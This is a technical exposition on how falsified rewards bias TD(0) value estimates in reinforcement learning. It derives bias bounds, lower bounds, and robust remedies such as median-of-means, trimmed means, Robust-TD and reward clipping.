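For small ε, corrupting a tenth as many rewards makes the variance about ten times as large. The table shows the effect on the estimate in the one-state process with a true reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1. The true value is 10, but in every row the estimate averages 20 in the long run. The last two columns give the estimate's standard deviation, its typical distance from that average.

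| Fraction corrupted (ε) | False reward | Standard deviation of observed rewards | Standard deviation of estimate, constant α = 0.1 | Standard deviation of estimate, sample mean of 10,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10,001 | 100.0 | 70.9 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, a run of 10,000 steps contains one false reward on average. About 37% of runs contain none, and their sample mean ends at the correct value of 10. Another 37% contain exactly one and end at 20, and the rest end at 30 or more. A person watching the estimates could detect the attack from swings this large, but TD(0) itself does not react to them.

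### Remedies that reduce noise but not bias

Collecting more data reduces the variance of the estimate but does not remove the bias from false rewards. In the row with ε = 0.01, the mean squared error of the sample mean, which is its squared bias plus its variance, is about 199 after 100 steps, 101 after 10,000 and 100.01 after a million. The variance has almost vanished by then, but the squared bias is still 100. Loh likewise notes that under Huber contamination, the sample mean does not converge to the true mean unless the false data happen to have that mean.

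Reducing the step size α from 0.1 to 0.01 also lowers the estimate's standard deviation in the same row from 7.1 to 2.2, but the estimate still fluctuates around 20. The effect of each false reward takes 693 steps to halve instead of 69, so the learner recovers more slowly if the attack stops. Bhandari and colleagues say their bounds justify the common practice of starting with a large step size and halving it whenever the error seems to stop falling. Under attack, this practice makes the estimate settle closer and closer to the corrupted limit.

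Another standard technique is to keep the step size constant and report the average of all the weights so far. In the one-state process, this gives nearly the same answer as the sample mean. A false reward's effects on the weight, summed over all later steps, total 1/(1 − γ) per unit of reward, and averaging over T steps divides that total by T. A false reward of 100,000 in a run of 10,000 steps therefore raises the averaged estimate by about 100, as before, or by less if it comes so late that most of its effect would fall after the run ends. With averaging, late false rewards no longer do more damage than early ones, but the breakdown point is still 0.

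Better features reduce the error in representing the true values, but they don't protect against false rewards because they help the learner represent false values just as well. Under the swap attack, the lookup table ends up off by 1 in each state, while the single-feature learner's estimate stays at 5 and is off by only 0.5. An attack that raised both rewards would move the single-feature estimate as easily as the lookup table's.

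Projecting the weights after each TD(0) update limits the damage. If the weight vector is longer than a chosen radius, it is shrunk back to that length. Bhandari and colleagues add this step so that their proof works for data from a single run of the chain, and they regard it mainly as a tool for the analysis, not a practical proposal. Their formula for a safe radius uses an upper limit on the true rewards. With a limit of 1, it gives about 63 for the one-state process, far above the true value of 10. False rewards of a million on 0.1% of steps would then push the estimate up to 63 each time, and with α = 0.1 it would average about 15. With α = 0.01 it would average about 37, because the estimate takes longer to come down after each jump. A smaller step size therefore increases the bias of the projected version in this case, though it does not increase the bias of plain TD(0).

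### What convergence guarantees assume about rewards

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the weights converge but not how quickly. Later papers bounded the error after a given number of steps. The early finite-time guarantees assumed that every observation was an independent draw, according to *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mitra, 2024). Bhandari and colleagues then covered data from a single run of the chain by adding the projection step, and *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning* (Srikant and Ying, 2019) removed the need for that step.

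These guarantees require limits on the rewards. Bhandari and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds a fixed r_max in absolute value. For independent data, the noise term in their bounds is proportional to the variance of the updates at the point where TD(0) converges. For data from a single run, it is proportional to (r_max + 2 × radius)², so it grows with the largest possible reward even if such rewards are rare.

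Srikant and Ying also assume bounded rewards. They show that with a constant step size, the weights end up within some distance of the limit. Their bound on the long-run squared distance contains a constant that grows with the cube of the largest reward. Multiplying the largest reward by ten can therefore loosen the bound by a factor of up to a thousand, while the actual variance in the table above grows only about tenfold from one row to the next. Their analysis also requires a smaller step size when rewards are larger.

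Chandak and Borkar (2025), in *A Concentration Bound for TD(0) with Function Approximation*, prove a bound that holds with high probability at every step after a certain point. They assume a fixed reward for each state and remark that random rewards would only add noise that their proof could handle. This is true only if the noise averages to zero, so the remark does not cover false rewards that shift the mean.

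A fixed, finite false reward for each state need not violate any of the boundedness assumptions. One can treat the corrupted data as coming from a larger process whose state also records whether the current reward is false. All its rewards are bounded, so a theorem such as Srikant and Ying's applies and guarantees that the weights approach the corrupted limit. The false rewards instead violate the assumption that observed rewards have the true means. Maity and Mitra criticize the earlier guarantees for relying on this assumption and for allowing only rewards that are fixed or have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare.

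### Two meanings of "robust"

*Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (Kobeissi and Berthier, 2026) proves that with independent samples, a small enough constant step size and averaged weights, the mean squared error in the estimated values shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. "Robust" here means that the rate does not get worse when the features are ill-conditioned, or nearly redundant, not that plain TD(0) has protection against false rewards.

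A delivery robot's features might include both its distance and its travel time to the depot. The two are almost proportional, so the data provide little information about how to divide the weight between them. Earlier guarantees with a rate of 1/k contain a factor of 1/ω or 1/ω², where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ, the matrix that measures how strongly the features vary together. When features are nearly redundant, ω is close to zero and those bounds become almost useless. Kobeissi and Berthier's bound does not contain ω. Bhandari and colleagues use "robust" in a similar sense, for step sizes and bounds that do not depend on ω.

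This kind of robustness gives no protection against false rewards. Kobeissi and Berthier assume only that the average squared reward is bounded, and any fixed, finite false rewards satisfy that assumption. In their analysis, the limit of TD(0) depends on the average product of reward and features, whatever the source of the rewards. If 1% of the rewards in the one-state process are 101 instead of 1, their theorem guarantees that the estimate converges quickly to 20, although the true value is 10.

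Kobeissi and Berthier justify their assumption of independent samples by noting that many programs store past experience in a buffer and draw from it at random. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, used a buffer of 500,000 games. A buffer of past rewards contains the information needed to recognise 101 as unusual among thousands of 1s. But TD(0) treats each reward it draws from the buffer like a new one, so a false reward that stays in the buffer can bias the value estimates more than once.

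## Theory: how large the bias is when false rewards are bounded

An adversary who must keep false rewards close to the true ones can bias TD(0) only by a limited amount. Suppose the false reward C(s) differs from the true mean reward R(s) by at most B in every state. The mean shift ε(C − R) then lies between −εB and εB in every state.

Some applications already have such a limit, as star ratings do. If the range of the true rewards is known, the learner can also impose the limit by replacing any reward outside that range with the nearest endpoint. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses this step to reduce unbounded corruption to the bounded case.

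### The largest bias in a lookup table

With a lookup table, TD(0) converges to the exact values for the average rewards it observes. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true rewards from the one for the observed rewards gives an equation for the bias x:

x = ε(C − R) + γPx, so x = ε(I − γP)⁻¹(C − R)

The bias is therefore the value function of a process with the same transitions, in which the reward in each state is the mean shift in that state.

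Let m be the largest bias in any state, ignoring its sign. Each entry of Px is an average of the biases in the possible next states, so it cannot exceed m. The equation then gives m ≤ εB + γm, and rearranging gives

m ≤ εB/(1 − γ)

An adversary reaches this limit by setting every false reward B above the true mean, or every one B below it. The mean reward then shifts by εB at every step, and the discounted sum of these shifts is εB(1 + γ + γ² + …) = εB/(1 − γ) in every state. The table shows the largest bias for B = 1.

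| Fraction of rewards corrupted (ε) | Largest bias, γ = 0.9 | Largest bias, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bias ten times larger, but the largest possible value grows by the same factor. The bias is therefore at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value at any discount factor.

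A bias that is small relative to the largest possible value can still be large relative to the true value. Suppose a recommendation system gets a reward of 1 for a click, and users click 1% of the time in every state. At γ = 0.9 the true value is 0.1. An adversary who replaces 1% of the records with fake clicks raises the observed click rate to 1.99% and the estimated value to 0.199, almost double the true value.

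If the adversary varies the false rewards over time, the estimates may not converge, but with shrinking step sizes they still end up within εB/(1 − γ) of the true values. This is because the average update reduces the largest error whenever that error exceeds εB/(1 − γ).

### Discounted visits

The entries of the inverse matrix are expected discounted visits because the matrix is a sum over future steps:

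(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry of Pᵏ in row s and column s′ is the probability that the process is in s′ exactly k steps after starting in s, and the sum weights each probability by γᵏ. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, calls the resulting matrix the successor representation. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, trace the idea to work by Peter Dayan in 1993 and note that column s′ lists the values that all states would have if s′ gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave 0.

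Each row of the matrix adds up to 1/(1 − γ), because the process visits one state per step. In the two-state example, 5.5 and 4.5 add up to 10. A constant shift therefore has the same effect on every state, however the process moves between them.

With a lookup table, raising the reward in one state never lowers the estimate for another, because no entry of the matrix is negative. An adversary can therefore raise all the estimates as far as possible by reporting the highest allowed reward in every state.

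An adversary who can falsify rewards in only one state biases the estimate for s most by choosing the state with the largest entry in row s. The average estimate over all visits rises most if the adversary chooses the state that the process visits most, because each unit of mean shift in s′ raises that average by π(s′)/(1 − γ), where π(s′) is the share of time spent in s′.

False rewards in s′ always affect the estimate for s′ at least as much as any other estimate, because a process that starts elsewhere has to reach s′ first, and discounting reduces the effect on the way. For example, Huang and Zhu simulated a row of 20 states with γ = 0.9, where an attacker raised the cost in the last state by 19. With a lookup table, this would raise the limit of the estimate by 70.9 in that state, 44.4 in the state next to it, 6.9 five states away, and 0.02 at the far end. Each step away from the falsified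 state reduces the effect by about 37%.

### The two-state example with rewards between 0 and 1

Suppose an adversary corrupts 1% of the rewards in the two-state example and every false reward must lie between 0 and 1. State 1 already gives the highest allowed reward and state 2 the lowest, so the adversary can only lower the average reward in state 1 and only raise it in state 2, each by at most 0.01.

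| False reward in state 1 | False reward in state 2 | Limit for state 1 | Limit for state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 (true) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.545 | 4.555 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.445 | 4.455 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.49 | 4.51 |

The adversary can raise the values by at most 0.045 and 0.055, which are 0.01 times the discounted visits to state 2. These increases are about half the general limit of 0.1 because the adversary can raise rewards in only one of the two states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the adversary would have to falsify every reward to swap the two values, whereas falsifying 1% was enough when the false rewards had no limit.

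### The same bound for linear features

With linear features, the limits with true and with partly false rewards each satisfy the projected Bellman equation. Let x now be the difference between the two lists of estimated values, Φθ̃* − Φθ*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

x = Π(ε(C − R) + γPx)

where Π is again the projection. To bound x, measure its size by the same visit-weighted root-mean-square that serves to prove convergence. This is the visit-weighted norm, written ‖x‖_D.

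Multiplying by P cannot increase this norm. P replaces each entry by an average over the next states, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Because the chain visits states in the same proportions at the next step, the weights still match. The projection cannot increase the norm either, because a list, its projection and the gap between them form a right triangle in which the original list is the longest side. So ‖x‖_D ≤ ‖ε(C − R)‖_D + γ‖x‖_D, and therefore

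‖x‖_D ≤ ‖ε(C − R)‖_D/(1 − γ) ≤ εB/(1 − γ)

This is the lookup-table bound applied to a weighted average over states instead of to each state separately. The middle expression is tighter if the adversary can falsify rewards in only some states. If those states account for 1% of visits, the largest possible norm of the mean shift falls from εB to 0.1εB, because the norm contains a square root.

An adversary can reach the bound with a constant shift in reward if the features can express the same value for every state. The two-state learner whose single feature is +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 cannot give both states the same nonzero value. Its two estimates are always negatives of each other, so its expected estimate for the next state is always zero and bootstrapping adds nothing to the bias. Its largest possible bias is εB, a tenth of the general bound at γ = 0.9.

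Features can also reverse the direction of the bias in some states, which cannot happen in a lookup table. Huang and Zhu's learner fit a quadratic curve to the 20 states. Solving for its TD(0) limit shows that the higher cost in the last state raises the estimated cost by 54.5 there and by 8.8 at the opposite end, but lowers it by about 7 around state 7. In the visit-weighted norm, the bias is 20.4, about half the bound of 42.5.

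### The bound on the weights

The weights can change by more than the estimated values. A lemma from Bhandari and colleagues says that the length of any weight vector is at most 1/√ω times the visit-weighted norm of the values it produces, where ω is again the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ. Applied to the difference between the two limits, this gives

‖θ̃* − θ*‖₂ ≤ εB/((1 − γ)√ω)

In the two-state lookup table, ω is 0.5. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, a constant shift raises both weights by 0.1. The length of that change is 0.1/√0.5 ≈ 0.141, so the adversary reaches this bound too.

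When ω is small, the weights can change a lot while the estimates change little. The delivery robot with nearly redundant features for distance and travel time might learn a weight that is far too high for one and far too low for the other, and the two errors would nearly cancel. The bound on values is usually more informative for judging the harm from false rewards. The bound on weights matters if somebody interprets individual weights or reuses them in states where the usual relation between the features no longer holds.

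### Rarely visited states

The visit-weighted bias can be small even when the estimate for a rarely visited state is far off. If the process spends one step in 10,000 in a state, the squared error there has a weight of 0.0001, so the bound on the norm allows that state's estimate to be off by up to 100 times εB/(1 − γ).

With a lookup table, the error cannot get that large, because the bias in each state is at most εB/(1 − γ). The learner gets few true rewards from a rarely visited state, but the Huber adversary also gets few chances to falsify them, so the proportion of false rewards stays at ε. Rare visits therefore slow down plain TD(0) but do not raise its largest possible bias in the limit. Maity and Mitra suggest that rare visits should favour the adversary, since the learner has little data about such states. The error bound for their robust variant of TD(0) grows as visits become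 rarer, but they do not prove that this growth is necessary. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removes a similar factor from the bias term for a robust form of Q-learning when only rewards are corrupted.

Shared features can produce much larger errors. Suppose the robot's only feature is its distance from the depot. At each step, independently of the past, the distance is 100 km with probability 0.0001 and 1 km otherwise. The learner has one weight, a value per kilometre. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and let every false reward be 1 above the true one. The false rewards then raise the weight by about 0.0093, and so raise the estimate by 0.0093 at 1 km and by 0.93 at 100 km. The visit-weighted bias is 0.013, but the error in the rare state is more than nine times the largest bias a lookup table could have. Even if the adversary falsified rewards only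 at 1 km, the estimate at 100 km would be off by 0.92, because the learner uses the same weight at both distances.

Rare states are also more exposed if the adversary can choose which rewards to falsify. Under strong contamination, an adversary could falsify every reward in states that together make up less than a fraction ε of visits. The mean shift in those states could then reach B instead of εB, even in a lookup table. If the adversary can change each reward by at most B, the limit on the visit-weighted bias becomes √ε·B/(1 − γ). At ε = 0.01, this is ten times the limit for a Huber adversary.

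### Huang and Zhu's earlier bound

Huang and Zhu published essentially the same bound in 2020 for an attacker who falsifies every reward consistently. They proved that the visit-weighted bias is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the visit-weighted norm of the change in costs. Replacing the change in costs with the mean shift ε(C − R) gives the bound for Huber contamination, because TD(0) converges to the same limit in both cases.

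The result covers the whole TD(λ) family. TD(λ) uses each temporal-difference error to correct earlier states as well as the current one, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. TD(0) corrects only the current state, while TD(1) in effect learns from the full discounted sum of later rewards, without bootstrapping. A higher λ puts more rewards into each target, which can multiply the mean shift by up to 1/(1 − γλ), but it also makes the target rely less on estimates that are already biased. These two effects cancel in the bound, so it is the same for every λ.

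One step of their proof cancels ΦᵀD from both sides of an equation, which is valid only when there are as many features as states. With fewer features, the projection has to stay in the equation, as in the derivation above. Their bound still holds because projecting never increases the norm.

Huang and Zhu conclude that the choice of λ does not affect robustness. This holds for the bound, and in a lookup table it also holds for the bias, because every λ leads to the same limit. With fewer features than states, the bias can depend heavily on λ. For the robot with a single distance feature, the same false rewards shift the estimate at 100 km by 0.93 under TD(0) and by 5.05 under TD(1). In the row of 20 states, TD(0) has the slightly larger visit-weighted bias, at 20.4 compared with 19.1 for TD(1).

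They also bound the total distance from the true values by adding the error due to the features. This added error does depend on λ. The factor of about 2.3 for TD(0) at γ = 0.9 falls to 1 for TD(1), which attains the smallest error the features allow.

### When a limited total leaves no bias

If the total corruption is fixed, the bias goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The same can be true if the total keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the one-state process, with the step sizes that make the estimate a sample mean, reward changes that add up to at most S after T steps cause a bias of at most S/(T(1 − γ)), which goes to zero whenever S/T does. For example, if S is the square root of T and γ = 0.9, the bias is at most 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million.

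With more states and features, the bias depends on how fast the step sizes shrink. *Weighted averaging and stochastic approximation* (Wang, Chong and Kulkarni, 1997) proves that each algorithm in a broad class of noisy step-by-step algorithms converges if and only if a weighted average of its noise converges. False rewards can be treated as part of the noise. If the step size is proportional to 1/t, no late stretch of training has much more weight than its share of the steps, so false rewards leave no bias in the limit if their total over T steps grows more slowly than T.

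If step sizes shrink more slowly, the same total can keep the estimates from settling. Suppose the one-state learner uses a step size of t^(−2/3), which still meets the conditions for convergence with true rewards. Starting at step one million, each time t reaches a power of ten, the adversary falsifies every reward for the next 10·t^(2/3) steps. Each burst moves the estimate about 63% of the way to the value it would have if all rewards were false. The bursts take up a shrinking share of the steps but keep disturbing the estimate. Averaging all the estimates so far solves this problem, because the average gives the bursts no more weight than their share of the steps. Wang and co-authors likewise found that averaged algorithms tolerate a larger class of noise.

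A slowly growing total of false reward is much more dangerous when the learner chooses its own actions. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that with unbounded rewards, a total on the order of √T can steer any learner with near-optimal performance guarantees to a policy of the attacker's choice. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the effect of such a total on value estimates vanishes for states and actions that the learner keeps visiting in proportion to T. An attacker can exploit the states and actions that the learner stops visiting. In policy evaluation with TD(0), the policy is fixed, so the process keeps returning to every state and true rewards eventually outweigh the false ones.

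That can take a very long time. If the adversary adds a total of 100 to the rewards in a state that the process visits once in 10,000 steps, the average observed reward there is still off by about 1 after a million steps. Even with no rare states, a poorly chosen step size can make early errors last. In the two-state example with a step size of 1/t, an error in the average of the two estimates shrinks only as t^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many steps. With a step size of 20/(t + 20), the same error shrinks roughly as 1/t.

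## Theory: the bias no method can avoid, and what robust TD learning achieves

False rewards can bias plain TD(0) without limit because it gives every reward its full weight. A better method can remove most of that bias, but no method can remove all of it when true rewards vary, because the adversary can then make two different processes produce the same data. Maity and Mitra proved a lower bound on the error of every method and designed a variant of TD(0), Robust-TD, whose error stays finite however large the false rewards are.

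### Two processes that no method can tell apart

The proof uses two single-state processes, so the value in each is the mean reward divided by 1 − γ. In process A, the true reward is ρ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1 − ε)) and 0 otherwise. Process B is the same except that its rare reward is −ρ/√ε. Here ρ² is an upper limit on the variance of the true rewards, and the variance in both processes is below ρ²/2.

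With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the rare reward is 10 in process A and −10 in process B, and it occurs about once every 396 steps. The mean rewards are 0.02525 and −0.02525, so the true values are 0.2525 and −0.2525.

In process A, the adversary reports −10 for half of the rewards it replaces, 0 for a quarter and 10 for a quarter. In process B, it reports 10 for half, 0 for a quarter and −10 for a quarter. The table shows how often each reward is observed, as a percentage of all steps, split into true and false reports.

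| Observed reward | Process A (true + false) | Process B (true + false) | Total in either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 98.75 + 0.25 | 98.75 + 0.25 | 99 |
| −10 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 |

A learner sees only the last column, so any method must give the same answer for both processes. The true values are 0.505 apart, so that answer is off by at least 0.2525 for one of them. More data do not help, because the frequencies are the same for both processes. For general ρ, ε and γ, the gap between the two values is ρ√ε/(2(1 − ε)(1 − γ)). Maity and Mitra conclude that every method, on some process, has an error of at least a constant times ρ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least one half.

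The same idea gives a larger error if the adversary uses its full power. Suppose the rare true reward occurs four times as often, with probability ε/(1 − ε), and the adversary replaces each reward it corrupts with the rare reward of the other process. In the example, the learner then receives 10 on 1% of steps, −10 on 1% and 0 on the rest in either process. The variance of the true rewards is still just under 1, but the true values are 1.01 and −1.01. Every method therefore has an error of at least 1.01 on one of the two processes.

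The square root comes from the variance limit. A true reward that occurs with probability ε can be as large as about ρ/√ε without exceeding that limit, and it then contributes ε × ρ/√ε = ρ√ε to the mean. The adversary can imitate or cancel any event that rare. Cutting the corruption fraction by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the unavoidable error only by a factor of 10.

If true rewards do not vary within a state, ρ is 0 and the lower bound disappears. Maity and Mitra (2025) point out in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that a learner can then recover each true reward exactly by taking the median of the rewards observed in each state. In the two-state example under the swap attack, about 99% of the rewards in state 1 are 1, so their median is 1, and the median in state 2 is 0. A learner that used these medians would find the true values, 5.5 and 4.5.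 TD(0) swaps these values when given the same data, so the bias in this example comes entirely from the method.

### The median of means

When true rewards vary, the median can be a poor substitute for the mean. For example, the median is 0 for the state that gives a reward of 1,000 on one visit in 1,000. The median of means, a method from the 1980s, is a compromise that splits the data into equal buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the median of the averages.

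Suppose a learner has 1,000 rewards from one state. The 990 true ones follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the 10 false ones are all 100,000. The plain average is about 1,001. If the learner instead divides the rewards at random into 40 buckets of 25, at most 10 buckets, and usually about 9, contain a false reward. Those buckets have averages of about 4,000 or more, while the other averages mostly lie within 0.2 of 1. The median of the 40 averages falls among the clean ones, at about 1.08. It is slightly too high because the buckets with false rewards all rank at the top, but it would be the same if each false reward were a billion.

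The number of buckets determines how much corruption the method tolerates. With one bucket, the method is the ordinary mean, and with 1,000 buckets it is the ordinary median. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) recommends at least twice as many buckets as false data points, so that clean buckets are in the majority wherever the false points fall. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attacker who can choose where to put false points needs to place one in only half the buckets to defeat the method. In the example, 20 well-placed false rewards, 2% of the data, could move the median anywhere.

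A Huber adversary cannot choose which rewards to corrupt. A bucket of m rewards is clean with probability (1 − ε)^m, which at ε = 0.01 falls below one half once m reaches 69. Buckets therefore cannot be much larger than 1/ε. The average of 1/ε true rewards has a standard deviation of ρ√ε, so the method cannot reduce the noise below that level. Its error has the same order as the lower bound.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out how this error depends on the distribution of the true data. They assume strong contamination. The table gives the error that remains with unlimited data, leaving out constant factors and the scale of the data. It also covers the trimmed mean, which sets extreme values aside before averaging.

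| True data | Median of means | Trimmed mean | Best possible | Best possible at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) | not known | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 |
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε | 0.1 |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Normal | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | 0.01 |

The median of means achieves the better rates only if the number of buckets suits the kind of data, an adjustment the trimmed mean doesn't need. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that the number suited to data with finite variance leaves an error of order √ε even when the data are normally distributed.

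For their robust form of Q-learning, Maity and Mitra switched to a trimmed mean, which uses half the data to find a low and a high cutoff and averages the other half within those cutoffs. With the 1,000 rewards above and cutoffs at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the estimate averages about 1.02, which is closer to the true mean than the median of means is.

### How Robust-TD works

Robust-TD replaces the reward term of the TD(0) update, φ(s_t)r_t, with a robust estimate of its true long-run average b̄ and leaves the rest of the update as it was. After an initial period in which it only collects data, it does the following at each step:

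1. It multiplies the observed reward by each of the K features of the current state and stores the K products.
2. For each feature, it takes every τ-th product from the whole history. Successive states of a chain are often related, so the gap τ must be long enough to make the selected products nearly independent. The learner sets it to the chain's mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on the current one, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the run length.
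3. It splits the selected products for each feature into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages. The K medians form the estimate b̂.
4. If the length of b̂ exceeds a threshold, it replaces b̂ with zero.
5. It updates the weights by θ ← θ + α(A_tθ + b̂).

Maity and Mitra considered two simpler designs. Estimating the mean reward and the share of visits separately for each state would require storing numbers for every state, which linear features are meant to avoid. Taking the median of means of the raw rewards would estimate the average reward over all states, not b̄, which weights each reward by the features of its state.

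In the two-state example, b̄ is (0.5, 0). Suppose the estimates are 4 and 3, α = 0.1, and the process moves from state 1 to state 2. With an accurate b̂, Robust-TD changes the estimate for state 1 by 0.1 × (0.9 × 3 − 4 + 0.5) = −0.08, to 3.92. A false reward of −99 would take TD(0)'s estimate for state 1 to −6.03, but in Robust-TD it only adds one entry to a long history. If the process moves from state 2 to state 1 instead, Robust-TD raises the estimate for state 1 by 0.05, even though the process has just left state 2. Individual steps therefore differ from TD(0)'s, but their average equals TD(0)'s average step with true rewards.

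The threshold in step 4 protects against the rare cases in which false rewards reach most of the buckets. The median of means is accurate with high probability, but in those cases the adversary could make b̂ as large as it likes, and a few of them would make the expected squared error enormous. Maity and Mitra set the threshold just high enough that an accurate b̂ never exceeds it.

### What the guarantee says

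After T steps, the expected squared distance between the weights and the clean limit θ* is at most

Õ(τ̄σ²G/T) + O(εσ₁²G), where G = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²)

O leaves out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors. τ̄ is a mixing time. σ₁ is the largest of 1, ρ and the bound on the mean rewards, and σ also accounts for the norms of θ* and the starting weights. As before, ω is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ.

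The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, at about the same rate as for TD(0) with true rewards. The second term remains, but it does not depend on the size of the false rewards, so a false reward of a billion weakens the guarantee no more than one of 100. A squared error of order ε is an error of order √ε, so the guarantee matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε and 1 − γ.

Robust-TD's error bound depends on the noise differently from the lower bound. The lower bound is proportional to ρ and is zero when rewards do not vary, while Robust-TD's bound depends on σ₁, which is never below 1. Robust-TD takes the median of products of features and rewards, and these products vary from state to state even when each state always gives the same reward.

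Maity and Mitra acknowledge that the factor K/ω² has no matching lower bound either, but part of it is unavoidable. Suppose a lookup table covers m states that the process visits equally often, and either every state has the rewards of process A or every state has those of process B. If the adversary can force an error of at least e in the one-state problem, it can force a squared error of at least me² over the whole table. Since ω is 1/m in such a table, this accounts for a factor of 1/ω and leaves K/ω unexplained.

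Robust-TD has a weakness of its own with rarely visited states. Its formula for the number of buckets limits each bucket to at most 1/(12ε) products, or 16 at ε = 0.005. In a lookup table with 100 equally visited states, the product for a given state is 0 whenever the process is in another state, so about 85% of buckets contain no visit to that state and have an average of 0. The median is then 0 for every state, and all the value estimates shrink toward 0, whatever the true rewards are and even when there are no false rewards. More data do not help, because the number of buckets grows with the data. This is consistent with the theorem, since K/ω² is a million here and the guarantee allows very large errors.

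When ε = 0.005 and values are stored in a lookup table, the same thing happens to any state that accounts for less than about 4% of visits. Using features that are nonzero in most states avoids the problem, as does keeping a separate reward history for each state. Maity and Mitra's robust Q-learning keeps one for each state-action pair.

### What Robust-TD needs to know and store

Robust-TD's settings depend on the corruption fraction ε, a limit on the mean and variance of the rewards, the mixing time, ω and the length of the run. The first two are the hardest to know under attack. An upper limit on ε is enough, as Maity and Mitra explain for Q-learning, but the guarantee then depends on that limit instead of the true fraction. They also showed that robust Q-learning can work without limits on the rewards if its threshold grows slowly over time.

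Robust-TD needs much more memory than TD(0). Both store K weights, but Robust-TD also stores the whole history and recomputes K medians at every step. With ten features and a million steps, it stores ten million products. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* reduces the memory needed for Q-learning by storing only one batch of data at a time, and suggests reducing it further with robust averages that process rewards one by one.

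The guarantee also covers a much narrower range of ε than the Huber model, which allows any ε below one half. The theorem on the median of means requires N ≥ 4Lτ, where N is the number of stored observations and L is the number of buckets. If n is the number of observations left after subsampling, then L > 12εn and nτ ≥ N. Therefore 4Lτ > 48εN, and the condition can hold only if ε is below 1/48, or about 2.1%. The proof for Robust-TD uses a looser estimate and assumes ε ≤ 1/192, or about 0.5%, but the Robust-TD theorem does not state this restriction.

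Even within that range, the constants are large. For the two-state example with ε = 0.005, a run must last about 2.1 million steps for N ≥ 4Lτ to hold even at its last step. Most of this comes from subsampling. If successive states were known to be independent, the learner could use every observation, and about 22,000 steps would be enough. The proof is cautious, and Robust-TD may work with less data, as it does in Maity and Mitra's simulations. The limit on ε is also not inherent in the median of means, which de Juan and Mazuelas proved tolerates corruption of up to 40% in independent data.

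### Capping each reward

If the range of the true rewards is known, a learner doesn't need medians and can run plain TD(0) on rewards clipped to that range. The bias is then at most εW/(1 − γ), where W is the width of the range. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* proves a matching result for estimating a mean from a finite sample, where knowing the range reduces the part of the error due to corruption from order √ε to order ε.

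This is consistent with the lower bound. The rare rewards in processes A and B are ρ/√ε and −ρ/√ε, so a range that includes both has a width of at least 2ρ/√ε. Multiplying that width by ε gives at least 2ρ√ε. A narrower range rules these two processes out.

Even then, no method can avoid an error of order ε. In the recommendation system example, fake clicks raise the observed click rate from 1% to 1.99%. The observed rate would also be 1.99% if users clicked 2.01% of the time and the adversary erased the clicks in 1% of the records. At γ = 0.9, the true value is 0.1 in the first case and 0.201 in the second, so every method errs by at least 0.05 in one of them. The largest possible bias of capped TD(0) with rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.1, about twice that minimum.

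Heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme values are fairly common, have no such range. Any cap then cuts off part of the true rewards. Suppose the learner caps all rewards at c in either direction, and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared true reward in every state. A reward of size r above c loses r − c, which is never more than r²/(4c), so the cap changes the true mean by at most σ²/(4c). The false rewards, now no larger than c, shift it by at most ε(c + |R|). A low cap loses more of the true rewards, and a high cap lets in more of the false ones. The two effects balance at

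c = σ/(2√ε)

which gives a total mean shift of at most σ√ε + ε|R|. Since the bound for linear features holds for any mean shift, the visit-weighted bias is at most (σ√ε + εR_max)/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest mean reward in absolute value.

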